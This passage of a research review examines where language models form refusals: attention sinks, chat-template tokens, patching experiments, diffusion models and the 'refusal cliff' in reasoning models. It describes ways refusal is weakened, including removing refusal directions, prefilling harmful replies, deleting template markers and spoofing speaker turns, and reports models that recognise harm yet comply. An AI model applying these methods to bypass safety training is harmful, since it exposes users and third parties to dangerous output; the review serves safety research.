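Punctuation may be the best candidate for a token that is both a sink and a store of information. Sinks form on full stops and commas, and Hu and colleagues triggered refusals by patching a question mark, but those results come from different experiments. To connect them, researchers would need to measure both attention to the question mark and its effect on refusal in the same heads.

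Assistant headers can hold safety information without this connection to sinks. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts an assistant header into a reply in progress and finds that the header's hidden state separates harmful from harmless text more clearly as the reply gets longer. This suggests the header gathers information from the preceding text, which the start token can't do.

### How an empty sink could still affect refusal

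In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a no-op sink as a gate on the head's output. With the sink's value vector close to zero, the output at position $t$ is

$$O_t = (1 - A_{t,\text{sink}})\sum_{j \ne \text{sink}} \tilde{A}_{t,j}\,v_j$$

where $\tilde{A}_{t,j}$ are the attention weights on the other tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The factor $1 - A_{t,\text{sink}}$ is the gate. Suppose a head at the last template token looks for signs of danger in the request. If it gives the sink 90 percent of its attention on a harmless request and 30 percent on a harmful one, the gate rises from 0.1 to 0.7, and whatever the head takes from the request counts seven times as much.

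In this example, the information about danger is in the request's hidden states and in the query at the last template token, not in the sink. That query determines how much attention the sink gets, so disrupting attention to the sink could change whether the model refuses, even though copying the sink's contents between the two runs would have no effect.

More attention to the sink could weaken or strengthen refusal, depending on the head. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), which studies reasoning models, identifies a small group of heads whose outputs reduce the refusal score on harmful prompts. If one of these heads gave more attention to an empty sink, it would reduce the score less. Refusal would weaken if the same happened to a head whose output raises the score. An average over all heads could hide both changes.

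Fu and colleagues also scored each head by averaging its gate over all tokens, and found that some heads stay active across many texts while many others contribute little. A direct test of this account would compare the gate at each template token on matched harmful and harmless requests, then change the gate to see whether the model's decision changes.

The sink's own value vector may matter too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) measure how much each token contributes to the direction of an attention output:

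$$c_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\cos(o_i, \tilde{v}_j)$$

Here $\tilde{v}_j$ is the token's value vector after the output projection, and $o_i$ is the combined attention output at position $i$. The measure includes direction as well as size, so a token's contribution is negative if its value vector points away from the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 8 percent of the variation in the first token's contribution, compared with 45 percent for other tokens.

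The first token's value vectors tended to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, while the other tokens' averaged about +0.2 with each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that the sink cancels a drift in the output that builds up when a head gives small amounts of attention to many unimportant tokens.

With this cancellation, a head can be quietest when the sink gets only part of its attention. Their approximation for the length of the output is

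$$\|o\| \approx \sqrt{\alpha^2 s^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention on the sink, $s$ the length of its value vector, $\kappa$ the average length of the others and $\gamma$ their average inner product with the sink's vector. If $s$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the output has length 2 with no attention on the sink and 1 with all attention on it. At 75 percent it falls to about 0.79, because the two parts partly cancel.

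To test whether the cancellation matters, they scaled down the sink's value vector in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. But Fu and colleagues report that setting the first token's value to zero caused a negligible loss of performance, so it is unclear how much the cancellation matters in practice. Neither result concerns refusal. A sink that cancels weak signals might suppress a faint sign of danger, or it might remove noise that would otherwise obscure one.

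### Sink attention in harmful and refusing replies

The closest study to a direct test comes from research on harmful fine-tuning, in which further training on harmful examples weakens a model's safety training. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare how strongly each head attends to the sink when a harmful prompt comes with a harmful answer and when it comes with a refusal. They first find the token that receives the most attention across all heads. A head's sink value $\alpha_h$ is the average attention that other tokens give to it, and its sink divergence is

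$$d_h = \alpha_h(\text{harmful answer}) - \alpha_h(\text{refusal})$$

A head that gives the sink 62 percent of its attention in the first case and 58 percent in the second has a divergence of +0.04. About half the heads had positive divergences and half had negative ones.

When Liu and colleagues put more harmful examples in the fine-tuning data, more heads had positive divergence. In Llama-3-8B fine-tuned with Lisa, an existing defence, the number rose from 553 to 580 of 1,024 heads as the harmful share went from zero to one half, and the model became more harmful. Head count and harmfulness are therefore correlated, but a change of 27 heads is small, and fine-tuning changes many other things at the same time.

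They then disabled heads by setting their outputs to zero. Disabling the heads with positive divergence probably made the model less harmful. The paper says so in the figure caption, the heading of the passage, the introduction and the later argument, but one sentence says that disabling these heads increased harmfulness and that disabling heads with negative divergence reduced it. That sentence is probably a slip, because the next one concludes that the positive heads contribute to harmful behaviour.

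Even with the direction settled, this test doesn't isolate the sink's effect. Disabling a head removes everything it does, including the information it copies from the request and from earlier parts of the reply. A better test would keep the head working and change only how much it attends to the sink.

Sink divergence is also measured on complete prompts with their answers, not when the model chooses its first word. The two datasets contain different replies, so a head could have high divergence because harmful answers differ from refusals in length or wording. To connect sink divergence to the decision at the template, researchers would have to measure it before the reply, using matched harmful and harmless requests.

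Liu and colleagues compared their measure, sink divergence, with another based on whether a head's output is larger for harmful answers than for refusals. The two measures had opposite signs for 508 heads in Llama-3-8B, almost exactly half. Each measure splits the heads roughly evenly, so two unrelated measures would differ in sign about as often. Sink divergence therefore doesn't seem to identify the same heads as a simple difference in output size. Liu and colleagues still built a fine-tuning defence on sink divergence, but it gives little reason to think that the sink itself carries refusal.

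### Models that don't need a sink token

Some recent models give a head another way to contribute little. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every attention head in these models has a learned number in the denominator of its softmax. With $b$ for that number and $s_{ij}$ for the match between query and key, the attention weights become

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{n \le i}\exp(s_{in})}$$

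The weights on actual tokens can now add up to less than one. If $\exp(b)$ is 9 and the sum over tokens is 1, the head gives the tokens only 10 percent of its attention, and the other 90 percent has no effect. The learned number has no value vector, so it can't carry a refusal or any other information about the request. Half of the layers also restrict attention to a window of 128 tokens, so tokens after the first 128 can't attend to the start token in those layers.

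Fu and colleagues found no first-token sink in the attention maps of models with this design. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal can evidently work without a first-token sink.

It is less clear whether the learned sink changes how refusal works. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports that removing gpt-oss-20b's end-of-prompt refusal direction reversed only 4 percent of refusals. It also reports that a signal for moral content remained readable at the model's decision token, where it narrowly beat a matched control, 0.53 to 0.48. The signal did not beat the control at any other decision position in the comparison. The learned sink might explain these differences, but so might the fact that gpt-oss reasons before it answers, which most of the models in earlier refusal studies don't do.

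Reasoning can make refusal harder to change in a model with ordinary attention. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason, using 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered it with a refusal direction from the end of the instruction:

| Reasoning | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original reasoning kept fixed | 39% |
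| Reasoning removed | 70% |
| New reasoning written during steering | 94% |

The original reasoning helped the model keep refusing despite the steering. When Yang and colleagues gave the model the new reasoning without steering, it still answered 48 percent of the requests. The reasoning text therefore carries part of the decision, and a study of gpt-oss has to separate its effect from the learned sink's. The two experiments also used different interventions, so the gap between 4 percent and the figures in the table doesn't measure the effect of either one.

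Gated attention provides a second comparison because it also lets a head reduce its output without a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites an experiment in which gating cut attention to the first token from 46.7 to 4.8 percent in a 15-billion-parameter model. The paper's own test on models with about a million parameters didn't reproduce the effect, but those models may be too small to show it.

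Qwen3.5 uses gated attention, and Weng and colleagues found the least clear path from attention to refusal in Qwen3.5-9B. Gating might explain this, but Qwen3.5 also differs from ordinary transformers in another way. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes the 2-billion-parameter version, in which about three-quarters of the layers use linear attention. These layers compress earlier text into a running state instead of attending to each token separately. According to the paper, earlier work hadn't established what happens when researchers remove refusal directions taken from such layers.

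Comparing matched models would answer the question more clearly. Fu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1 and 2 billion parameters from scratch with ordinary attention, a learned sink or gated attention. If researchers gave such models the same safety training and chat template, they could test whether removing the usual sink changes where refusal can be read or how much the model relies on the template.

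Falcon-Mamba is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) finds a readable refusal direction in it, using the same difference-in-means method as the transformer studies. Strengthening this direction throughout the reply when a probe detected a harmful prompt made the model more resistant to jailbreaks. The success rate of attacks that asked it to play a persona fell by more than half, to 30 percent. A refusal direction can therefore form and influence the reply in a model that has no attention sinks.

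## Does the token matter, or its place?

In a normal chat prompt, the word "assistant" always comes right after the request and right before the reply. Experiments on ordinary prompts therefore can't show whether refusal is readable there because of the token or because of its place. Any token that follows the request can attend to all of it, so the place alone might explain this. To separate the two, researchers have to move the template tokens or put different tokens in their usual position.

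### Inserting a header partway through a reply

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports the most informative experiment of this kind. The team interrupted replies at many points, inserted the model's own assistant header, and trained linear probes on the hidden state of one header token to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones. For comparison, they also trained probes on the last reply token before the interruption.

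The 11,000 harmful replies came from a GPT model that the team had jailbroken by fine-tuning. The 22,000 harmless ones came in equal parts from the public datasets WildChat and WildJailbreak. The team cut each reply to 500 tokens and took a reading every 25 tokens, which gave 600,000 examples for training and 60,000 for validation. Two-thirds of the examples were harmless, so a probe that labeled every example harmless would be right 67 percent of the time.

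They tested nine open-weight models with 2 to 120 billion parameters. A wide range of middle layers worked, and for each model they settled on one layer and one header token, including these:

| Model | Token read | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | part of the marker that closes the user's instruction | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | "assistant" | 15 |
| Ministral-8B | the marker that closes the user's instruction | 14 |
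| Gemma 2, 2B / 9B / 27B | "model" | 9 / 23 / 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "assistant" | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120B | the marker that opens the message text | 33 |

Probes on the header states reached more than 99.5 percent accuracy across the model families and consistently beat probes on the last generated token. Llama 2 and Ministral have no role word in this part of their templates, so the word "assistant" can't be essential. The tokens in the table are alike in that a reply normally follows them.

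The last generated token is a weak rival, though. Its identity changes from one reply to the next, and that alone can blur a reading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured this problem at the last token of the user's instruction. For each of 75 training runs, it calculated how much of the variation in a harm direction's readings came from the identity of that token:

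$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the average reading for each final token}}{\text{variance of all readings}}$$

If requests ending in a question mark all have readings of about 2 and requests ending in a full stop all have readings of about 6, then $\eta^2$ is close to 1, and the reading reflects punctuation more than harm. The final token's identity explained the readings in 71 of the 75 runs. A fixed token removes this source of variation, so it would give a cleaner reading even if the model did nothing special at that token.

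*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), which studies meaning in general rather than harm, concludes that generated text also spreads its information over many tokens. A probe on the average of the last 25 tokens would have been a fairer comparison for the header.

A second comparison, in Llama-3.1-8B, deals with the first of these problems. The team inserted different tokens at the same point and trained a probe on each. The probe trained on a line break did worse than the probes trained on the end-of-turn token and on the word "assistant" inserted alone. If only the place mattered, the line break and "assistant" probes should have done equally well, because both tokens are constant and can attend to exactly the same text.

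The role word often gave the best reading, sometimes better than the last token of the full header. This is also hard to explain by position alone, because the last token comes later and can use everything the role word can. The last token doesn't always give a good reading in ordinary prompts either. *Before the Last Token* (2026) found that a probe missed some jailbreak prompts at the final token but detected the harmful request when applied to the request's own words.

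### Why the header might work

The line break isn't a neutral token because it occurs constantly inside replies, where the model uses it to start the next sentence or list item, whereas an end-of-turn token never appears in the middle of a normal reply. The header tokens could have done better because they were out of place, or because any special token would have. It would help to add two controls, one that inserts the user's header and one that inserts a reserved token the model never saw in training.

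Another possibility is that the model has learned what the header means. In training, an end-of-turn token followed by an assistant header marks the end of one reply and the start of another, and the model has learned to refuse at the start of a reply. An inserted header may therefore make the model reassess the conversation. If so, the token's identity matters only because it signals a new turn.

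*Any-Depth Alignment* tracked seven internal features linked to refusal, in layers 18 to 24 of Gemma 2, through a harmful reply. The features were almost inactive during the reply but became active on the inserted header, especially on the word "model" and the line break after it. In Llama, a line break inserted alone gave a poor reading, so the tokens before the line break seem to make the difference. This explanation is tentative because the Gemma result is a single example and the tool used to find the features came from the base version of the model.

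If models track turns by meaning, other signs of a new turn should work as well. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) argues that they often do. Chat templates make special tokens the only valid sign of who is speaking, and a two-layer transformer could follow that rule by looking up the token after each turn-opening marker. But other cues also predict the speaker well in training data, so training does little to push a model towards the strict rule. The paper found that all the frontier models it tested were highly susceptible to text that imitates another speaker's turn. Weng and colleagues report a compatible result. When they ended a plain-text prompt with "Assistant response:", they still found writing towards refusal at the colon.

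The harmful replies all came from one jailbroken GPT model, so a probe could have learned to recognise that model's style rather than harm. This wouldn't easily explain why "assistant" beats a line break, because both probes used the same replies. But the comparison might then show only that the header summarises the preceding text well in general, with no special connection to safety.

Tests on other text make it unlikely that the probe detects only style. As a runtime check on Gemma-2-9B's own output, the probe cut the success rate of four jailbreak attacks from more than 50 percent to 2 percent. It wrongly flagged only 0.4 percent of replies to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

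Inserting the header also changed what the models wrote. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Gemma-2-9B returned to refusing in only 0.4 percent of cases after the team prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful reply, but in 90.8 percent when they inserted a header at that point. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from Anthropic, refused less than 25 percent of the time after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95 percent of the time with the header inserted, even after 500 tokens. The header therefore does more than make an existing signal easier to read. However, the line-break comparison covers only probe accuracy, so it would be useful to test how often a line break, or a sentence such as "Let me start again", brings back a refusal.

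### Removing or replacing the template

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* started from the opposite experiment, which keeps the request and removes the template tokens. Llama 2 may stop refusing a harmful request when the single marker that closes the user's instruction is missing. The researchers took the drop in refusals as a sign that refusal forms at the template tokens, at least in some cases.

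Removing the marker changes several things at once. The prompt becomes unfamiliar, since the model has rarely or never had to reply without the marker. The model may also not treat the user's turn as finished. After "tell me how to make a bomb", a likely continuation is "at home without anyone noticing", which is neither a refusal nor a decision to help.

Removing the marker also changes which token comes last before the reply. The model now has to predict the first word of its reply from the last word of the request, whose hidden state still represents that word. And with fewer tokens between the request and the reply, the model has fewer positions at which to process the request before it answers. Any of these changes could lower the refusal rate, even if the marker itself has no special connection to refusal.

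Replacing the template is a better test than deleting it, because a replacement still puts tokens between the request and the reply. But the model isn't familiar with the wrong template, so it could refuse less often because its chat behaviour has generally weakened. To rule that out, a study would have to show that the model still answers harmless requests properly in the same format.

The part of the template that matters seems to depend on the model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed different parts of the template from the prompts of models trained on another model's outputs, and found that no single part fully accounted for their loss of safety.

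Refusal doesn't require a standard chat template. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports refusals from base models, which have no fixed chat format. This is hard to reconcile with a strong claim that refusal depends on particular tokens, but chat training could still move an existing tendency to refuse onto those tokens.

### Models without a fixed writing order

In an ordinary chat model, the first word of a reply is both the first one the model chooses and the one nearest the template. Diffusion language models can choose a word in the middle of the reply before the first one. They start with a reply made entirely of mask tokens, and at each step they predict every masked word and commit to a few of the predictions, until no masks remain. They also have no causal mask.

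Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used this freedom to study when a word emerges separately from where it appears in the response. They studied LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained from scratch as a diffusion model, and Dream-7B, which started from an ordinary language model. When the safety-trained versions refused, the words "sorry" and "can't" emerged within the first 8 percent of the steps and the first 2 to 8 percent of positions. The design doesn't require words that emerge early to appear near the start of the response, but these still did.

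They then inserted a fixed phrase into the masked reply before the first step, at different places in a 128-token window. The time was the same in every case and only the place varied. The compliance phrase was "Sure, here are the following steps:", and the refusal phrase was "I'm sorry, I can't help you." The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe reply to harmful requests:

| Model and phrase | No phrase | At 1% | At 25% | At 75% |
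|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, safety-trained, compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream, safety-trained, compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |
| LLaDA, base, refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream, base, refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |

Place matters here, because the same words had a much larger effect at the start of the reply. The effect may shrink later partly because a compliance phrase three-quarters of the way through leaves fewer than 32 tokens for the harmful steps it introduces, so a judge has less to find unsafe. In LLaDA, though, the phrase still had a sizeable effect at that point, which fits Wang and colleagues' conclusion that an early commitment affects safety wherever it appears.

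The step at which a model commits to a refusal word also matters. On 100 harmful prompts, the researchers had the models commit to "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step if either was the top prediction at any position. This made the base models safer when done in the earliest steps, but the benefit faded after about step 8. Signs of refusal can also appear and then disappear. In LLaDA, they appeared in 98 percent of the runs that ended in an unsafe answer, but the model committed to a refusal word in only 4 percent of those runs.

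Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about place. They also prefilled LLaDA's replies, to 100 harmful questions, and found that attacks succeeded more often when the prefilled phrase came later in the reply. After an affirmative opening, the model often returned to a refusal. With a phrase such as "The next step is" in the middle, it might begin with a refusal, then drop it so that the reply fit the text ahead.

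The wording probably explains much of the disagreement. Xie and colleagues used affirmative phrases at the start and procedural ones in the middle, so wording and place changed together. Unlike "Sure", "The next step is" implies that harmful steps have already appeared. Wang and colleagues kept the wording the same, so their study is the better test of place. The two studies also used different harmful requests and judges.

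Xie and colleagues raise another difficulty for the comparison with ordinary models, which is that diffusion models make limited use of their ability to write in any order. When they tracked 50 prompts, LLaDA filled in its replies almost from left to right, for harmful and harmless requests alike. It probably learned this from text, where refusals, like most sentences, make sense in that order. The usual decoding method reinforces this by dividing LLaDA's reply into blocks and completing them from left to right.

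These experiments vary places in the reply, so they don't test the template tokens directly. A further test could patch the template tokens in LLaDA and compare the effect with patching the request. LLaDA has no causal mask, so even the first word of a request can draw on the whole of it, and the template tokens no longer have better access to the request than its own words do. If patching the template tokens still had the larger effect on refusal, their place alone couldn't explain it.

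### What the moving sinks add

Attention sinks in diffusion models also show that either a token's identity or its place can determine whether it becomes a sink. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found that LLaDA's sinks consistently form on punctuation, white space and end-of-sequence tokens. *DAWN* (2026) likewise found that these sinks are mostly punctuation and special tokens. In Dream, sinks depend on place instead. They often start at the rightmost masked token and move left as the model fills in the reply, whatever the words are. A third model, MMaDA, has fewer sinks, and most of them stay in the same position.

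Rulli and colleagues attribute Dream's pattern to its origin as an ordinary language model. If they are right, a model's training history can determine whether it relies on the kind of token or the token's position, so a single answer is unlikely to hold for all chat models. However, they compared only three models, which differ in many ways besides their starting points.

Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, put a number on the movement. At each step $t$ they computed the average position of the sinks, weighted by the attention $m_t(i)$ that each position $i$ receives, and then took its variance over time:

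$$c_t = \frac{\sum_{i \in S_t} m_t(i)\, i}{\sum_{i \in S_t} m_t(i)}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \text{Var}_t(c_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the set of sinks. Two equally strong sinks at positions 10 and 30 give an average of 20. If both stay there, the variance is zero. The variance was close to zero in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream. Losing their sinks also hurts diffusion models much less. Rulli and colleagues found only a minor drop in performance when they masked them.

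In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Zhang, Xie and colleagues added a dedicated sink token to diffusion models and varied its position. The token could attend only to itself, but all the other tokens could attend to it. In a model with half a billion parameters, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 44.7 percent to 55.5 percent with the token at the front and 56.1 percent with it at the end. On four other benchmarks, the two placements also differed by about two points or less.

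For an attention sink, the token's function matters far more than its position. The added token can't take in any of the text, and the natural sinks in LLaDA have value vectors less than a third as long as those of ordinary tokens (2.36 against 7.60). Both are signs of a no-op sink. A template token that carries refusal has to collect information about the request, so this result doesn't transfer to it.

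### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would cross the two factors: several kinds of token, each in several places, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The accounts make different predictions about two of the combinations:

| What matters | Neutral tokens in the template's usual place | Role word partway through a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Place alone | Refusal as strong as usual | No stronger than with a neutral token there |
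| The token alone | Refusal weaker | Refusal strong |
| Signs of a new turn | Refusal weaker, unless other cues mark the turn | Refusal strong if the text looks like a new turn |

The experiment should measure both the refusal rate and the effect of patching the token, not just probe accuracy. It should also use as many neutral tokens as there are tokens in the template, so that the number of positions available to the model stays the same.

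Changing the prompt of a finished model has a built-in limitation, because every unusual token is also unfamiliar. Training can remove it. Starting from one base model, a developer could train some copies with template X and others with template Y, using the same requests and replies, and then test every copy with both templates. If $R_{XY}$ is the refusal rate of a model trained on X and tested on Y, the effect of matching the training tokens is

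$$D = \frac{R_{XX} + R_{YY}}{2} - \frac{R_{XY} + R_{YX}}{2}$$

With refusal rates of 96 and 94 percent on the matched templates and 60 and 50 percent on the mismatched ones, $D$ is 40 points. Both templates appear on both sides of the subtraction, so any advantage X already had from pretraining cancels out. The same calculation for an unrelated habit, such as keeping to a requested length, would show how much of the 40 points is a general loss of chat behaviour. Another group of copies could have all the fixed tokens before the request. If these models refused just as reliably, refusal wouldn't need a fixed token after the request.

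Each version would need several training runs, because a difference between one X model and one Y model might be due to chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows that models trained with the same recipe can have different weaknesses.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *Any-Depth Alignment* covers the role word partway through a reply and compares tokens in one model. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* includes a non-chat template, but it aimed to explain a loss of safety after distillation, not to compare different tokens in the same place. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) has the cleanest swap, changing only the role tag around a passage, across several model families. But it measures how often models explicitly point out errors, not how often they refuse. Kim and Kim changed the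 training replies but not the template. The main part still missing is crossed training on two templates, with refusal as the outcome.

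## Is the decision made at the template or read from it?

Two patching studies seem to give opposite answers, but both can be right because the teams changed different things and held different things fixed. Leong and colleagues weakened refusal by replacing values at the template tokens, while replacing values at the words of the request did little. This suggests that the model decides at the template. Hu and colleagues caused refusals by patching a state just after the harmful word, and in Llama this worked about twice as often as patching the last token of the prompt. Their result suggests that the model has largely decided before the template begins.

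### What each patch leaves unchanged

Leong and colleagues swapped harmless values into one region at a time and looked at how the last token of the prompt changed. When they replaced the values at the request's words, the template tokens still contained all the information they had already received from the harmful request, so the test measured only the information that reaches the last token directly from the request.

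They also replaced the values but not the keys. Keys help set the attention weights, so the last token still divided its attention roughly as it would for a harmful request, when some heads attend less to the request. If a head gives the request 25 percent of its attention instead of 50 percent, replacing the request's values changes the head's output half as much, which also makes the request look less important.

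After Hu and colleagues patched the state from the bomb run into the cake run, they let the change affect the layers above the patch and all later tokens, including the template. Any effect they measured therefore includes whatever influence reached the reply through the template.

| | Leong and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Run that receives the patch | Harmful request | Harmless request |
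| What they copied | Values, in selected attention heads | Hidden states, in one or three layers |
| Where | All the request's words, or all template tokens except the last | One to six neighbouring tokens |
| Tokens after the patch | Keep their original values | Change in response |
| Outcome | Compliance score at the last token | Whether the model writes a refusal |

A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model's refusal score is

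$$s = 0.2R + 0.8T$$

where $R$ is a danger signal at the request's words and $T$ is the same signal at the template. The template only copies the request, so $T = R$ in any normal run. Both are 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The table shows what happens to the score under each kind of patch:

| Patch | Other region frozen | Change spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request signal into harmful run | 1.0 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 0 |
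| Harmless template signal into harmful run | 1.0 to 0.2 | 1.0 to 0.2 |
| Harmful request signal into harmless run | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 1.0 |
| Harmful template signal into harmless run | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 0.8 |

The same model gives both Leong's result and Hu's. Patching the request causes a drop of 0.2 when the template is frozen and 1.0 when the change can spread to it. Leong's comparison corresponds to the upper two rows, where the other region is frozen and patching the template has four times the effect of patching the request (0.8 against 0.2). Hu's corresponds to the lower two rows, where the change spreads and patching the request has the larger effect (1.0 against 0.8).

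More generally, if $s = aR + bT$ and $T = cR$, the request has a direct effect of $a$ on $s$ and a total effect of $a + bc$. Leong and colleagues estimated roughly $a$ and $b$, while Hu and colleagues estimated something closer to the total effect. The total effect of a whole request has to be large, because replacing all of its words at the bottom of the network is the same as asking a different question. A strong effect upstream of the template therefore doesn't count against Leong's finding.

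The example also shows a limit of Leong's finding. Patching the template in the example removes 80 percent of the score, even though the template decides nothing. The numbers would be the same if the request's words carried only the fact that someone wants a bomb and the template turned that fact into a decision to refuse. Telling these two explanations apart requires cases where the signals at the request and the template differ, such as harmful requests that a model answers. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, those requests looked harmful at their last word and acceptable at the end of the template, which is hard to explain if the template only copies an earlier decision.

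### Removing a refusal and causing one

The two studies also patched in opposite directions. In the terms of *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Leong's experiment tests what is necessary for a refusal and Hu's tests what is sufficient.

In the example above, it makes no difference whether a signal is added or removed because the score is a simple sum, but it does matter when signals combine in other ways. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, explains this with logic gates. If either of two signals is enough to cause a refusal, as in an OR gate, adding one to a harmless run causes a refusal, but removing one from a harmful run changes nothing because the other is still there. If refusal requires both signals, as in an AND gate, removing either one from a harmful run ends the refusal, but adding only one to a harmless run has no effect.

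Replacing the template's values made the models comply with many harmful requests, so what the last token reads directly from the request can't fully compensate. This rules out a simple OR gate, in which either route alone would trigger refusal, at least in the models where the patch worked.

Hu's experiment does not rule out an AND gate, in which the model refuses only if there is a danger signal at both the request and the template. Patching a single state was enough to cause a refusal, but the effect of the patch spread to later tokens. A bomb state patched in at the question mark can supply the signal at the request and also produce the one at the template. If refusal requires both signals, the patch is sufficient only because the template tokens can change in response to it.

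Combining the two designs would settle this. The experiment would copy the bomb state into the cake run, as Hu and colleagues did, while holding the template tokens before the last one at their cake values. If refusals largely disappeared, the template would be the main route from the harmful word to the reply. If refusals stayed about as common, the last token could get enough information directly from the request to produce them.

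### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models offer another test because their reasoning comes between the template at the end of the prompt and the visible answer. In these models, the fixed tokens just before the answer are an end-of-reasoning marker and the line breaks around it. If fixed tokens in that position have a special role in refusal, it should show up there.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, researchers trained a probe to predict refusal from the last layer's hidden state and applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score climbed, stayed high through the reasoning, and then dropped abruptly at these end-of-thinking tokens, the last few in the sequence. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff,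 and their scores sometimes rose at the end.

Before the drop, the poorly aligned models scored about as high as well-aligned relatives. The researchers conclude that these models recognise harmful requests and intend to refuse, but suppress the intention at the last moment. The drop was larger in deeper layers. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and inserted the end-of-thinking tokens early, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

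To look for the cause, they took each attention head's output at the cliff and passed it through the probe alone:

$$s_h = w \cdot \Delta h + b$$

Here $\Delta h$ is what the head adds to the residual stream, and $w$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A low score means the head pushes towards compliance. Only a small fraction of heads pushed strongly in that direction, mostly in deeper layers, and the researchers named them refusal suppression heads.

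Two of the poorly aligned models gave harmful answers to about 31 and 32 percent of JailbreakBench requests. Setting about 3 percent of their attention heads to zero brought the rate below 10 percent. Removing 10 percent of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers tested written replies only after removing fewer heads, because removing many can make the text incoherent.

The fall in harmful answers is stronger evidence than the refusal score, because the probe that measured the score also selected the heads. The fall shows that these heads contribute to compliance, but the method scales a head's output at every position, so the effect may not come from the end-of-thinking tokens. Removing the heads could also have changed the answer by changing the reasoning before it. Removing three percent of the heads is not a tiny intervention, since a model the size of Llama-3-8B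 has 1,024 heads and would lose about 31.

### Can one probe score every token?

The cliff depends on comparing probe scores from different positions, but the researchers trained the probe at only one position, the final token after the end-of-thinking marker. At that token, the last layer is about to produce the first word of the answer. During the reasoning, it is about to produce the next word of the reasoning, so a high score at those earlier positions may mean something else.

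A second problem is that the probe could have learned to detect harmful topics instead of refusal, because the refusals it was trained on came from AdvBench's harmful requests and the other examples were harmless conversations from UltraChat. Reasoning about a bomb could then score high because of its topic, whether or not the model is going to refuse. The probe also did well on JailbreakBench, but that test used new requests at the same token position.

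The score is more credible at the final token. The poorly aligned models scored low there on harmful requests, so the probe can't be responding to the topic alone. The plateau is doubtful evidence of an intention to refuse, because it may show only that the model recognises harm.

The fixed tokens could also shift the score for reasons unrelated to refusal. Well-aligned models show no cliff, which is good evidence against this. The researchers add that harmless requests produce no cliff either, but this is weaker evidence, because a score that is already low has little room to fall.

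In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) extracted two refusal directions from each of four open-weight reasoning models, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from the reasoning. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low, so a reading that works at one of these places may not work at the other.

Both directions still affected refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed each from every layer and position on 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, then scored the replies from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance:

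| Model | Direction from end of prompt | Direction from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The GPT-OSS-20B result is hard to reconcile with *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, where removing the end-of-prompt direction reversed only 4 percent of refusals. Some of the gap may exist because Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged over all the template tokens at the end of the prompt and chose the layer that worked best on a small part of their test set. Under their intervention, about 40 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's generations also never finished, and these were scored as zero.

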